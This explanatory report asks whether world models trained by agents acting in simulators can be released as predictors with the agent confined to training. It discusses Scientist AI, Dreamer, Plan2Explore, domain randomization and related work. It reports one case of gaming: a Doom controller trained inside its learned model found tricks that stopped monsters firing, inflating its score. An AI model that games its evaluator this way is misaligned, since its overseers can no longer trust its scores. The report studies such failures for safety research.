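# Training world models by acting in simulators: can agency be kept inside the sandbox?

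## Acting in a simulator and deploying only the predictor

A world model is a learned model that predicts the future observations or states of an environment. The simplest kind extrapolates from what it is given, such as continuing a video from its first few seconds. Others also take an action as input and predict what would follow. One way to train an action-conditioned model is to place an agent in a simulator, record what it does and what happens next, fit the model to the record, then discard the agent and release only the model.

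This approach is appealing for safety because goal-directed action, which many safety researchers regard as the dangerous part of advanced AI, happens only in the simulator during training. This report calls that arrangement confined agency. The deployed predictor is meant to answer questions without pursuing goals. The plan can fail if the model has not learned how an environment responds to action, or if it has learned the simulator's responses where the simulator is wrong.

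The vocabulary comes mostly from control engineering and reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and people use it loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, points out that researchers apply "world model" to video generators, learned simulators and even systems that output actions. A policy maps what a system has observed, together with its goal, to the action it takes, written π(action | history, goal). An action-conditioned world model predicts the next observation from the history and an action, written p(next observation | history, action). The two can share data and even a neural network, but in this standard form only the policy includes the goal.

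A planner is a procedure that searches over action sequences, scores them with a world model and picks one. In model predictive control, a long-established version, the planner executes only the first action of the best sequence, observes the result and plans again. An agent is a system that selects actions to reach goals, using a policy, a planner or a mixture of the two. A simulator is a program that stands in for the environment. It takes a state and an action and returns the next state, and its users can reset it as often as they like.

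### A block that always slides one metre

Suppose warehouse operators want a model that predicts how far a block slides after a push. On a level floor with friction coefficient μ, a block that starts at speed v stops after d = v²/(2μg), where g is 9.8 m/s². The warehouse has a smooth floor with μ = 0.2 and a rough one with μ = 0.4. The operators want every block to stop near a mark one metre away, and they have learned from experience to push at 2.0 m/s on the smooth floor and 2.8 m/s on the rough one. The formula gives 4.0/3.92 = 1.02 m on the smooth floor and 7.84/7.84 = 1.00 m on the rough one.

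A model trained on ten million of these pushes will learn to predict that blocks travel a metre. Distance barely varies across the log even though speed does, so using speed hardly improves the model's predictions. Its error on new pushes by the same operators is a centimetre or two. But for a push at 2.8 m/s on the smooth floor, it predicts 1 m, while the real block travels 7.84/3.92 = 2.0 m.

Carrying out that single push would have exposed the mistake. The distance doubles when the speed goes up and the floor stays the same, so speed matters. The model lacked interventional accuracy, which is the ability to predict the results of actions that someone sets from outside, including actions nobody has logged.

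This log has two separate faults. If the model's input shows which floor the block is on, the problem is coverage, the range of states and actions in the data, because the log contains no fast pushes on the smooth floor. If the input doesn't show the floor, the problem is confounding, because friction influences both the operators' choice of push and the outcome. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) illustrates both with steering. An autopilot that never turns hard provides no data on hard turns, and a skipper who feels the current and steers against it hides the rudder's effect. Ordinary regression does recover the effects of actions when the autopilot steers from the same camera image the model receives, with some random noise added across the full range of the rudder. Random push speeds would help in the warehouse in the same way, although a model that still had no information about the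 floor would learn only the average over the two floors.

Operators who compensate for friction are one example of a general problem. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) simulated a simple feedback controller of the kind that holds a room at a set temperature. The controller's output acts directly on the quantity it controls, but the correlation between the two was only 0.002 over a million time steps. The output had a correlation of −0.999 with the outside disturbance, although the two have no direct link. A longer record would not have revealed the causal link, because a controller works by cancelling disturbances.

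Trained models show a similar effect. *AnyGoal* (2026) took world models trained on expert runs, replaced the recorded action with others while holding the state fixed, and measured how much the prediction changed. In tasks such as inserting a peg, where the expert nearly always carries the peg toward the hole, predictions changed less in regions where the goal constrained the expert most. This is limited evidence about prediction, because a model can respond strongly to an action and still respond wrongly. The fault doesn't show up in the usual scores either. On the synthetic benchmark in *Do-JEPA* (2026), the model with the lowest prediction error had no representation of where an action enters the scene.

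### The dispute over learning without acting

Scientist AI, a prominent proposal for capable AI without agency, does not act at all. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025) describes a system with two parts. A world model generates causal theories that explain a set of observations and weights each theory by its probability. An inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories. The system has no persistent goals and keeps no state between queries. LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded in Montreal, is developing it. In a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio likened it to "a theoretical scientist not an experimental scientist". *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) presents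 a formal version that relies on consequence-invariant training, which never selects a predictor for the real-world effects of deploying its predictions. The predictor is still supposed to answer questions about interventions.

Critics object that Scientist AI, which takes no actions, will not be able to work out which causal model is correct. They argue that no learner can do so without taking actions or making causal assumptions. The argument goes back to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who wrote in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that passive observation alone cannot yield the effects of interventions, "regardless of how big the data". Bengio's own group has worked on the problem. *Learning Neural Causal Models from Unknown Interventions* (Ke, Bilaniuk and colleagues, 2019), which Bengio co-wrote, starts from the theoretical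 limits of observational data.

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) proves a theorem that quantifies this limit, using environments that produce identical logs but call for different behaviour. In the worst case, any learner confined to the logs falls short of the best achievable reward by at least 1/4, while one informative action identifies the environment and eliminates the shortfall. The shortfall is measured in reward from acting, but it arises because the learner doesn't know what an intervention would do.

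Defenders reply that causal assumptions are easy to find. Causes generally precede their effects, and people mostly use causal language correctly, so a model that learns from human text also learns a great deal about causation. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) gives formal support to both sides. For almost any true causal system, some neural network matches all the observational data but mispredicts the effects of interventions. If the learner also knows the causal diagram, meaning which variables directly influence which, it can recover the correct predictions under certain conditions.

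The block example shows how far each assumption goes. Knowing that the push comes first rules out the distance causing the speed, but doesn't show whether speed affects distance. A diagram with arrows from speed and floor to distance is not enough either, because the log still contains no fast push on the smooth floor. A physics textbook, however, contains the formula. Text is therefore a strong reply to the critics when a human experimenter has already made the intervention and written it up, but a weak one for a new material or an undocumented mechanism. The critics also complain that a system relying on written causal knowledge only looks up results and doesn't do science. That seems too harsh, since applying known laws to new cases is much of what people want from a predictor. The disagreement is mostly about how many important questions lie outside what people have already tried.

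LawZero's position on those questions is to stay uncertain. When two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system described in *The Scientist AI* averages across them and does not look for an experiment to separate them. For the fast push on the smooth floor, it might put half its probability on one metre and half on two. That reflects the uncertainty and is enough to warn somebody standing at the two-metre line, but it doesn't help in choosing a push. The odds may not be even, because the 2025 design weights theories by brevity as well as fit, and "every block slides a metre" is shorter than the friction formula. The system would then need data on other sliding objects to offset that advantage.

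In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network purely by imitation on records of an expert that first intervened on each of five variables and then used what it had found to maximize one of them. Variable D never influenced variable E in the training records, but it did in the test, and the network discovered the link through its own interventions and earned close to the best possible reward. So a passive learner can learn to experiment. However, the result concerns acting and depends on the learner intervening at test time, which a released predictor cannot do.

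### The pipeline and what it can release

The compromise is to let something act, but only in a simulator. For the warehouse the steps would be these:

1. Simulate: engineers write a program that models both floors.
2. Act: an agent pushes simulated blocks.
3. Learn: a world model trains on the record of pushes and distances.
4. Remove the agent: the developers delete the policy, the planner and the reward.
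5. Deploy: the world model answers questions about the real warehouse.

The compromise allows an agent during training and depends on removing it successfully before deployment, so it is not a version of Scientist AI. In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues carefully distinguish Scientist AI from a reinforcement-learning agent trained in a simulated environment, because they worry that such training could still produce dangerous behaviour.

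Simulators help with learning causes because they can remove confounding. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) notes that in a fully instrumented simulator, where the log holds everything the acting system knew, predicting from the log is the same as predicting the effect of an intervention. But full logging does not guarantee coverage. An agent rewarded for stopping blocks at the mark will settle on 2.0 and 2.8 m/s and reproduce the operators' useless log. To cover other speeds, it has to push badly on purpose or at random.

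The other limit is that the agent can discover only what the engineers built in. If they set μ = 0.3 for the smooth floor when the real value is 0.2, the model will predict that the fast push moves the block 1.33 m, but the real block will slide 2 m. Researchers call this mismatch the sim-to-real gap and measure it by how much performance or accuracy drops from simulator to reality.

The last step needs care too, because the same training run can yield three products, two of which are agents. The developers could release the policy, which looks at the floor and pushes. Or they could release the world model together with a planner and a goal. This system would predict the result of each candidate speed and choose the one that lands nearest the mark. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) reviews demonstrations in which V-JEPA 2 works this way. The model was trained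 on more than a million hours of video and then on fewer than 62 hours of robot video. Given a picture of the desired result, it planned movements for robot arms in two laboratories.

Predictor-only deployment means releasing the world model with no policy, planner or goal attached. Someone else proposes an action, such as a push, and the model predicts the result, such as how far an object moves. Genie 3, Google DeepMind's generator of interactive worlds, is close to this, since it simulates the consequences of actions without being given the goal of whoever is acting. *ProWorld* (2026) uses such a predictor to estimate how often robot policies would succeed, by running them inside the world model. Across 12 pairings of policy and task, the estimates correlated 0.95 with real success rates, against 0.33 and 0.67 for two rival models. These correlations are evidence of how well the model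 predicts success rates for whole policies, not the results of single actions.

A few lines of code can turn a predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user of their own design could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do to reach some goal, execute the answer and feed the new observations back in. Whether a system is only a predictor therefore depends on how people run it as much as on what it contains.

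### Skill at acting is not interventional accuracy

The warehouse operators are so good at their job that a policy copying them would put every block on the mark, but nobody could learn from it what a fast push does on the smooth floor. You could learn this from an operator who could push a block any requested distance on either floor. You would ask for two metres on the smooth floor and see which push the operator used.

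Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned this intuition into a theorem. They consider an agent that can achieve sequences of up to n sub-goals, with a success probability that falls short of the best possible by at most a fraction δ. By offering the agent choices between two such sequences and watching which it pursues, one can estimate the probability P of any transition in its environment with an error of at most

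√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

For an even-odds transition and δ = 0.1, the behaviour of an agent competent at sequences of 51 sub-goals gives the probability to within about 0.11. For sequences of two sub-goals (n = 2), the error bound is about 0.75, which is almost useless. A second theorem shows that the behaviour of agents that are optimal only at immediate goals reveals nothing useful about the probabilities. The proofs assume a finite, fully observed environment with fixed rules. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of these assumptions and extends the result to less general agents.

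Broad, long-range skill implies an accurate model only of the environment in which the agent is skilled. For an agent trained in a simulator, that environment is the simulator. Narrower skill implies much less, and experiments show that models can differ greatly in prediction accuracy but little in task success. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026), a language model trained to predict the next observation in a text-based household game differed from a control version trained on mismatched observations by 29.8% in prediction accuracy, but by only 2.75% in success rate on a single attempt at the tasks.

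Benchmarks rarely connect prediction accuracy with task success. According to the survey *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (2026), some test suites run a policy and score task success, while others score predictions that nobody acts on, and a high score on the second kind does not guarantee success on the first. Task success does not guarantee accurate predictions either. If a robot trained in a simulator walks well on real ground, its policy tolerates the simulator's errors, but a policy can do this by correcting itself at every step. A predictor cannot do the same when it predicts the result of a single push, because there is no later step in which to correct the error.

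## How actions in a simulator train a world model

A predictor's accuracy depends on which actions somebody tried before its release. Trying actions in a simulator is cheap, and developers usually do it in a loop:

1. Choose actions and carry them out in the simulator.
2. Record each observation, the action and the next observation.
3. Fit the model to all the records so far.
4. Find where its predictions are weak.
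5. Collect more data there and return to step 3.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) traces this loop of acting and model learning to Dyna, a 1990 design by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that combined real experience, model learning, planning and acting. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes a clear modern version, PlaNet. It begins with a few episodes of random actions and fits a model to them. A planner then uses the partly trained model to choose actions for a new episode, with a little random noise added, and the new episode joins the dataset. PlaNet keeps alternating between fitting the model and collecting episodes.

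This produces on-policy data, meaning data gathered by running the system that is being trained. Some errors show up in this data without anyone looking for them. If the model overrates an action, the planner will choose it, and the data will then include the action's actual result. But if the model underrates an action, the planner will avoid it, and the mistake can persist indefinitely. That may not matter for a system that needs only one good way to act, but a predictor also has to answer questions about bad actions.

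Developers can also look for a model's weak spots deliberately. *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) describes two ways to do this in robotics. People wore virtual-reality headsets and acted inside the learned model until they found regions it got wrong. The team also trained policies to earn artificially high scores by exploiting the model's errors. For a humanoid robot, the team collected targeted data and retrained over seven rounds.

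### The prediction loss and latent states

The simplest training objective penalizes the model whenever it gave a low probability to what happened next:

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(next observation | history, action)

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable weights. If the model's predictions are bell curves of fixed width, this amounts to minimizing squared error, such as the squared difference between the predicted and actual distance of a block. The sum includes only pushes in the log. If the log has no fast push on the smooth floor, the model's prediction for that push depends on how the network happens to extrapolate.

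A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers, most irrelevant to what happens next, and a single image can't show how fast anything is moving. World models therefore usually work with a latent state, which *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes as a summary of the information necessary for predicting the future.

PlaNet trains three main parts together. An encoder estimates the latent state s_t from the images and actions so far. A dynamics model predicts s_t from the previous state and action, without access to the new image. A decoder reconstructs the image o_t from s_t. The loss at each time step is

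−ln p(o_t | s_t) + KL[ q(s_t | images up to t, earlier actions) ‖ p(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) ].

The first term is large when the latent state has lost information that the decoder needs. The second is a KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here they are the dynamics model's forecast, p, and the encoder's estimate, q, which also uses the new image. After training, a user can encode the current situation, apply the dynamics model repeatedly to a proposed series of actions, and decode the result.

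The encoder can lower this loss by discarding whatever is hard to predict. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) addresses this problem in DreamerV3, a successor to PlaNet. Its loss pulls the forecast toward the encoder's estimate with a weight of 1, and the estimate toward the forecast with a weight of 0.1. Neither pull applies once the divergence falls below about 1.44 bits. Both systems also train their models to predict reward, which a predictor-only release would not need.

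### A policy that exploited its own model

Much of today's research follows *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which used two video games as simulators. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 episodes of random actions in each game. One network compressed every frame into a short list of numbers, and a second predicted a probability distribution for the next list, given the action. A controller with roughly a thousand parameters then learned to play.

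In the first game, a car race, the controller trained in the actual game and used the world model only for inputs. It averaged 906 points, compared with 632 when it received the compressed frame but not the second network's memory. In the second game, a level of the shooter Doom, it trained entirely inside the world model. It had to dodge fireballs, and its score was the number of time steps it survived, up to 2,100.

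The controller found a way to cheat. By moving in certain patterns it could stop the model's monsters from firing, or make fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to add randomness through a "temperature" setting, which controls how widely the model samples from the possible next states. They trained a controller at each of five temperatures and tested it in the real game:

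| Temperature | Average score inside the model | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random actions scored 210 in the real game. At the lowest temperature, the monsters in the learned game never fired, whatever the controller did, so the controller learned nothing about dodging. Raising the temperature made the learned game more random. Tricks that exploited the model's flaws became unreliable, and the controller had to learn to dodge. At temperatures that were too high, the learned game became too hard to learn from.

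These scores rate policies, but they also test the predictor, because the score inside the model is in effect a forecast of how long the policy will survive. The forecast was more than ten times too high at a temperature of 0.10 and 32% too high at 1.00, where the model samples from the distribution it learned. At 1.30 it came within 3%, although the extra noise may have offset the model's other errors. Individual scores varied widely around these averages.

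The model's worst errors were on actions that a policy had chosen because the model rated them highly. Deploying only the predictor removes that policy, but a user who asks about thousands of actions and picks the one with the best forecast selects for the same kind of error.

Random play was enough for these two games because they are simple. For harder ones, Ha and Schmidhuber proposed alternating between acting and model training, and suggested that the world model also learn to predict the agent's actions. A skill such as walking would then pass from the controller into the world model. That would be a mistake in a pipeline that ends by deleting the agent, because a copy of its policy would remain in the part the developers release.

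### Dreamer, from its own actions to recorded ones

*Dream to Control* (2019) introduced Dreamer, which replaced PlaNet's planner with a policy trained on imagined sequences. The world model generates these sequences, starting from states in the agent's past experience. The policy then acts in the environment, and the new experience improves the model.

DreamerV3 applied this loop to more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. In the video game Minecraft, it learned without human data to collect diamonds, a task that requires obtaining 12 items in sequence and takes an experienced player about 20 minutes. Every DreamerV3 agent that Hafner and colleagues trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps. These results are evidence about the policy, while the evidence about the predictor is mainly sample videos in which the model generated 45 frames from five initial frames and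 a list of actions.

Dreamer 4 (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*) learned Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play instead. Its policy trained inside the world model and first played the actual game in the final test, where it obtained diamonds in 0.7% of 1,000 episodes, each an hour long. The result isn't directly comparable with DreamerV3's, because DreamerV3 had simplified crafting commands.

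Hafner and colleagues also tested the predictor by having a human player attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in the best rival model. When the player placed a few blocks in that rival, it would fill in a large structure that nobody had built. This is a failure of interventional accuracy, because the rival generated what players often do next instead of what followed from this player's actions.

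A further experiment suggests that models need few recorded actions. The team trained on all 2,541 hours of video but supplied the keyboard and mouse actions for only 100 of those hours. On two standard measures of image similarity, this gave 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from supplying every action. But the test used other recordings of human play, so it is weak evidence about actions that people rarely take.

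Recorded data must also be selected carefully. Half of Dreamer 4's later training data consisted of sequences in which a player had completed a task. Dreamer 4 used these sequences to train the policy but excluded them from the prediction loss, because they would have made the model generate successful outcomes too readily. Dreamer 4 trains only the world model before this later stage, so a developer who stopped there would have a predictor without ever having trained an agent.

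GameNGen is closer to acting first and discarding the agent afterwards. According to *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (2024), the developers trained an agent to play Doom, recorded everything it did, from its first random moves to skilled play, and then trained a separate model on the recordings. They wanted varied, human-like play rather than the highest possible score, and keeping the clumsy early episodes added variety without extra effort.

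### Choosing which actions to try

Random actions require no agent, and they can be better training data than skilled actions. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) compared sources of data by how faithfully the resulting models simulated the effects of actions. In FourRooms, a small grid of connected rooms, models needed much more data from near-expert policies than from random actions, because an expert rarely tries alternative actions. Random actions worked less well in Push-T, a simulated pushing task, where the best source depended on which action sequences the test contained. Overall, one sample from a better source could be as useful as three from a worse one.

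Random actions fail as training data when they can't reach most of the environment. *Planning from Pixels in Environments with Combinatorially Hard Search Spaces* (2021) reports that they eventually do reach most of it in the puzzle game IceSlider, though adding data from a planner made learning faster and more stable. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) found a larger disadvantage for random actions in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, where world-model training on random moves led to substantially worse performance than training on a language model's own moves. But the random version also replaced the model's written reasoning with one fixed sentence, so the two versions differed in more than their moves. Both results concern success at the puzzles, not prediction accuracy.

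Scripted actions follow a fixed program, such as sweeping through every push speed or doing nothing. Doing nothing shows how the environment changes by itself. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes a dataset from 210 environments that combines inaction, random actions, expert play, expert play with noise, curiosity-driven actions and human play. Except in the human sessions, the source of actions often switches mid-episode, so an expert can bring the system to an unusual state and a random policy can take over from there.

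Agents pursuing a task reach states that random actions miss, but their data are narrow. In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) collected data with a Dreamer agent that was rewarded for making a simulated cheetah run forward. They then used its world model to train policies for running backward and for flipping in both directions. These policies did about as badly as ones trained with a world model that had learned from random actions.

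Their alternative, Plan2Explore, rewards an agent for reaching situations that the model cannot yet predict. It trains K small networks, five in the experiments, to predict the next observation in compressed form. The reward for taking action a in state s is the variance of their predictions:

D(s, a) = 1/(K − 1) × Σ_k (μ_k − μ̄)²

where μ_k is the prediction of network k and μ̄ is the average. Suppose five networks predict that a fast push on the smooth warehouse floor will move a block 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8 and 2.2 metres. Their average is 1.5 and the reward is 0.25. For a familiar push, with predictions between 0.98 and 1.02 metres, the reward would be about a thousand times smaller. The agent would try the fast push, the networks would train on the result, and the reward for repeating it would shrink.

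Rewarding disagreement has an advantage over the simpler method of rewarding prediction errors, which never disappear where the outcome is random. An agent rewarded for its errors could watch dice forever, but the networks all converge on the average outcome of the dice, so their disagreement fades. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019) had already used this reward. Plan2Explore added the step of training the exploring policy inside the world model, so that it could seek out situations it expected to be informative before encountering them.

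The method can miss an error that all five networks share. If they all learned from the warehouse log that every block slides a metre, their predictions would match, and the agent would have no reason to try the push that would reveal the error. Plan2Explore relies on differences in the networks' starting weights and in the order of their data to prevent such agreement.

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 simulated control tasks by training policies inside the finished model. The average score out of 1,000 was 564 with Plan2Explore, 489 with a reward for prediction error and 342 with random actions. A Dreamer agent that received the task rewards throughout scored 695. The benefit varied by task. Plan2Explore scored 784 at making the cheetah run, compared with less than 1 for random data, but on the hardest task of turning an object with a finger it scored 271, compared with 464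 for random data. These scores measure policies, so they only indirectly support the claim that curiosity produces a more accurate predictor.

Language models can explore more simply. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) sometimes instructs an agent to try creative and varied actions instead of doing its usual task.

Curiosity-driven exploration is easier in a simulator than on a real robot. *PlayWorld* (2026) explains that on a real robot, developers would have to update the model constantly as the robot moved, and shifts in the exploration reward would complicate monitoring and safety. Its robots perform a wide variety of behaviours instead. These difficulties are a practical reason to confine exploration to a simulator, where a reset undoes any damage the agent does.

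### Choosing which simulator to explore

When developers have many versions of a simulator, they also have to decide how much data to collect from each. Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023), in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, start from regret, which is the difference between the best achievable reward and the reward that a given policy earns. They want a world model from which one can later derive a low-regret policy for any task in any version. But nobody can calculate regret before knowing the task, so they prove an upper limit that does not depend on it:

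largest regret ≤ largest value over all versions of [ 4γ/(1 − γ)² × average model error ]

The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. The error is the distance between the predicted and true probabilities of the next state, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the behaviour of an explorer that seeks out errors. The formula is more useful as a guide than as a guarantee, because with a typical γ of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed 100 anyway, and the formula gives a lower limit only if the average error is below about 0.0025.

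The resulting algorithm, WAKER, collects more data from versions where the model's error seems largest. Since the true error is unknown, WAKER estimates it from the disagreement among several networks. It also picks a version uniformly at random 20% of the time, so that it eventually samples all of them.

Rigter and colleagues compared WAKER with choosing versions uniformly throughout. They tested policies on 100 random versions and averaged the ten worst results. In a task where a simulated robot sorts blocks, that average was 0.71 with WAKER and 0.40 with uniform selection. Collecting data only from the most complex version gave 0.24, so hard cases alone were poor training data. WAKER also reduced the predictor's image errors on the worst tenth of trajectories. This supports collecting data where the model is weak, although the trajectories came from competent task policies and did not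 test arbitrary actions.

### Whether a simulator needs an agent at all

The methods described so far collect data by moving something through the simulator. An engineer can also set the simulator to any state, try an action, reset it and try another. For the warehouse, testing every speed from 0 to 4 m/s in steps of 0.1 m/s on both floors takes 82 simulated pushes, which would supply the data missing from the ten million logged pushes. This involves no goal, reward or agent. It also lets the engineer compare different actions from exactly the same state, which is almost never possible with a real-world log.

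*Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* concludes from its FourRooms experiment that uniformly random actions from uniformly random starting states produce close to the best possible data. In Push-T, however, exhaustive coverage was already infeasible.

In larger environments, the states that matter may be extremely rare. Suppose a peg fits a hole only if its position falls within a 2 mm window in each of three directions, and the workspace is 500 mm wide in each. Even if the angle is always correct, a random placement will succeed about once in 16 million attempts. An engineer can put the peg in the hole by hand, but has to know in advance that this state matters.

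Complex states also have to be consistent. Adding a diamond pickaxe to a Minecraft player's inventory is easy, but it's much harder to write down a plausible state for a world after hours of digging and building, or for a large software project halfway through a redesign. Most random settings of such a system describe situations that could never occur. An agent that acts through a long series of legal moves reaches a consistent state automatically.

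Goal-directed exploration still helps here, even with the right simulator. When Rigter and colleagues kept WAKER's choice of versions but replaced the curious explorer with random actions, the block-sorting score fell from 0.71 to 0.007, probably because random movement seldom pushes a block anywhere informative. In *Planning Goals for Exploration* (2023), the agent goes further than curiosity alone by selecting a goal state that looks like a good starting point, travelling to it and exploring from there.

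A simulator allows a compromise between agents and direct control. An agent can get to states that are hard to reach once, while engineers save the simulator's state at many points along the way. The engineers can then return to each saved state and try a wide range of actions, including ones the agent would never choose. The agent's goals would still influence which states appear in the data, but not which actions the engineers try from them. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) does something similar with video games, starting both a random agent and a curious agent from a set of states chosen for each game.

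Recordings of skilled people could also supply the saved states, provided that the simulator can reproduce those states. Researchers would then need an agent only to explore states that people cannot reach and engineers cannot write down. That agent would need long-range skills beyond any human's, and safety researchers would be most anxious to confine an agent of this kind.

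## Training across many randomized simulators

However thoroughly an agent explores a simulator, the data it gathers describe that simulator's physics, including any values the engineers got wrong. Domain randomization is a common way to make this matter less. Engineers train across many versions of the simulator, each with physical or visual parameters drawn at random. The procedure has five steps:

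1. List the parameters that might be wrong, such as friction, mass, motor delay or lighting.
2. Choose a range for each one, often centred on a measured value.
3. At the start of every episode, draw a value for each parameter and build a simulator with those values.
4. Let the agent act in that simulator without seeing the values.
5. Train a single network on the episodes from all the simulators.

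If the network is a policy π, training maximizes its average reward over the draws, where ξ stands for one complete set of parameter values:

J(π) = E_ξ [ expected total reward of π in the simulator with parameters ξ ]

If the network is a world model, training minimizes its average prediction loss instead. Under the logarithmic loss from the previous section, the best possible predictor blends the forecasts of all the simulators:

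p(next observation | history, action) = Σ_ξ p(ξ | history) × p(next observation | history, action, ξ)

The first factor is the probability of each set of simulator parameters given everything observed so far. Before any observations, each simulator is weighted by how often training sampled it. As observations accumulate, the weight shifts to the simulators most likely to have produced them.

### Inferring friction from a test push

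Suppose the engineers don't know the friction of a warehouse floor, so they train a world model on simulated floors with a coefficient of friction μ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. A user asks how far a block will slide if it starts at 2.8 m/s. The answer is 4.0 m on the most slippery floor and 0.8 m on the roughest. If the model has no other information and every value of μ is equally likely, the mean of its forecast is 1.6 m, which could be wrong by more than two metres.

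Now somebody makes one test push on the real floor, at 2 m/s, and the block stops after 0.68 m. Rearranging the friction formula gives

μ = v²/(2gd) = 4/(2 × 9.8 × 0.68) ≈ 0.30

and with that value a push at 2.8 m/s should move the block 1.33 m. A network that has the test push in its memory can give this answer without any retraining, because it trained on thousands of floors where the result of one push helped to predict the next. It doesn't even have to work out the friction. Distance grows with the square of speed, so multiplying 0.68 m by (2.8/2)² gives 1.33 m as well.

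A network without memory receives only the speed of the current push, so it has to give the same answer on every floor. Randomization can make that answer a sensible compromise but not an accurate one. Developers usually add memory by using a recurrent network, such as an LSTM, which carries a list of numbers from one time step to the next. A simpler option is to feed the network a window of recent observations and actions.

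A policy makes its own test pushes as it works, but a predictor released without a policy can't, so its user has to supply a record of at least one push. Without that record, even a perfectly trained predictor can only return the wide average.

Step 4 also prevents the kind of confounding that spoiled the warehouse operators' log. If the agent could read μ from the simulator, it would push harder on rough floors, and the model would learn to infer a rough floor from a hard push.

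### Randomizing what the camera sees

Visual randomization, such as showing a network thousands of table colours, teaches it to ignore colour, because colour doesn't affect where a block is. When physical properties such as friction are randomized, the network has to infer them, because they affect where the block ends up.

In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) tested visual randomization on a network that located objects on a table from a single camera image. Every surface in the simulator had a random colour, gradient or chequered pattern, with no attempt at realism, and the lights, the camera position and up to ten irrelevant objects also varied. On 480 photographs of a real table, the network located objects to within about 1.5 cm on average, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 cm in simulation. A robot using its estimates picked up the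 right object in 38 of 40 attempts.

Accuracy depended on variety in the training images. It fell considerably when training used fewer than 1,000 sets of textures. Removing irrelevant objects from the training images raised the average error on cluttered real tables from 1.8 to 7.2 cm.

A later OpenAI paper, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), includes a starker comparison. OpenAI trained a vision network to estimate a cube's position and orientation, with and without randomization. Without it, the network's orientation error was 4° in simulation but 129° on real images, about what random guessing would give. With randomization, the error was 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° on real images.

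These results come from testing predictors, which is unusual in sim-to-real research. But the networks only estimate where something is now. They don't predict what would happen if somebody pushed it, so the results are evidence about a world model's encoder but not its dynamics.

Visual randomization is still used with much larger models. In *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors*, Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) trained a world-action model, a single network that generates both future camera images and the robot's actions. They started from a pretrained video generator and trained it on about 800 synthetic demonstrations for each of four tasks, varying textures, lighting, camera angles and object placement. They do not report varying the physics. On a real robot arm, the model succeeded in 35% of trials: 5 out of 10 at lifting a banana, 5 out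 of 10 at lifting a brick, 2 out of 10 at opening a drawer and 2 out of 10 at putting a strawberry in a bowl. A conventional policy trained on 50 real demonstrations per task averaged 25%.

Wang and colleagues describe this as an early result. They did not run a version without randomization, so much of the success may come from the pretrained video generator. The 35% measures how well the model acts. As evidence about prediction, they show generated images beside real ones from the strawberry task, and the two look alike as the arm approaches, grasps and lifts. They give no error figure, and the images follow actions the model chose itself, so the comparison can't show how well it would predict the result of an unusual action.

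### Randomizing the physics

In Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, a robot arm had to push a puck to a target on a table. The simulator had 95 random parameters, and some of the ranges were very wide. The mass of each part of the arm varied from a quarter of its nominal value to four times that value, and the damping of each joint from a fifth to twenty times. The team trained several policies entirely in simulation and then ran them on the real arm:

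| Policy | Success in randomized simulation | Success on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized, with an LSTM | 91% | 89% |
| Randomized, with the last 8 states and actions | 87% | 70% |
| Randomized, no memory | 83% | 67% |
| Not randomized, no memory | 51% | 0% |

Each real-world figure comes from 10 to 28 trials, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but the difference between some randomization and none is clear. The LSTM policy also worked when the team stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck.

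To find out which parameters mattered, Peng and colleagues trained more policies, each with one kind of randomization removed. Fixing the puck's friction reduced real-world success from 89% to 48%, and fixing the arm's masses reduced it to 64%. The largest drops came from two factors that an engineer guided only by textbook physics might not have randomized. Success fell to 29% with a fixed delay between actions and to 25% without simulated sensor noise.

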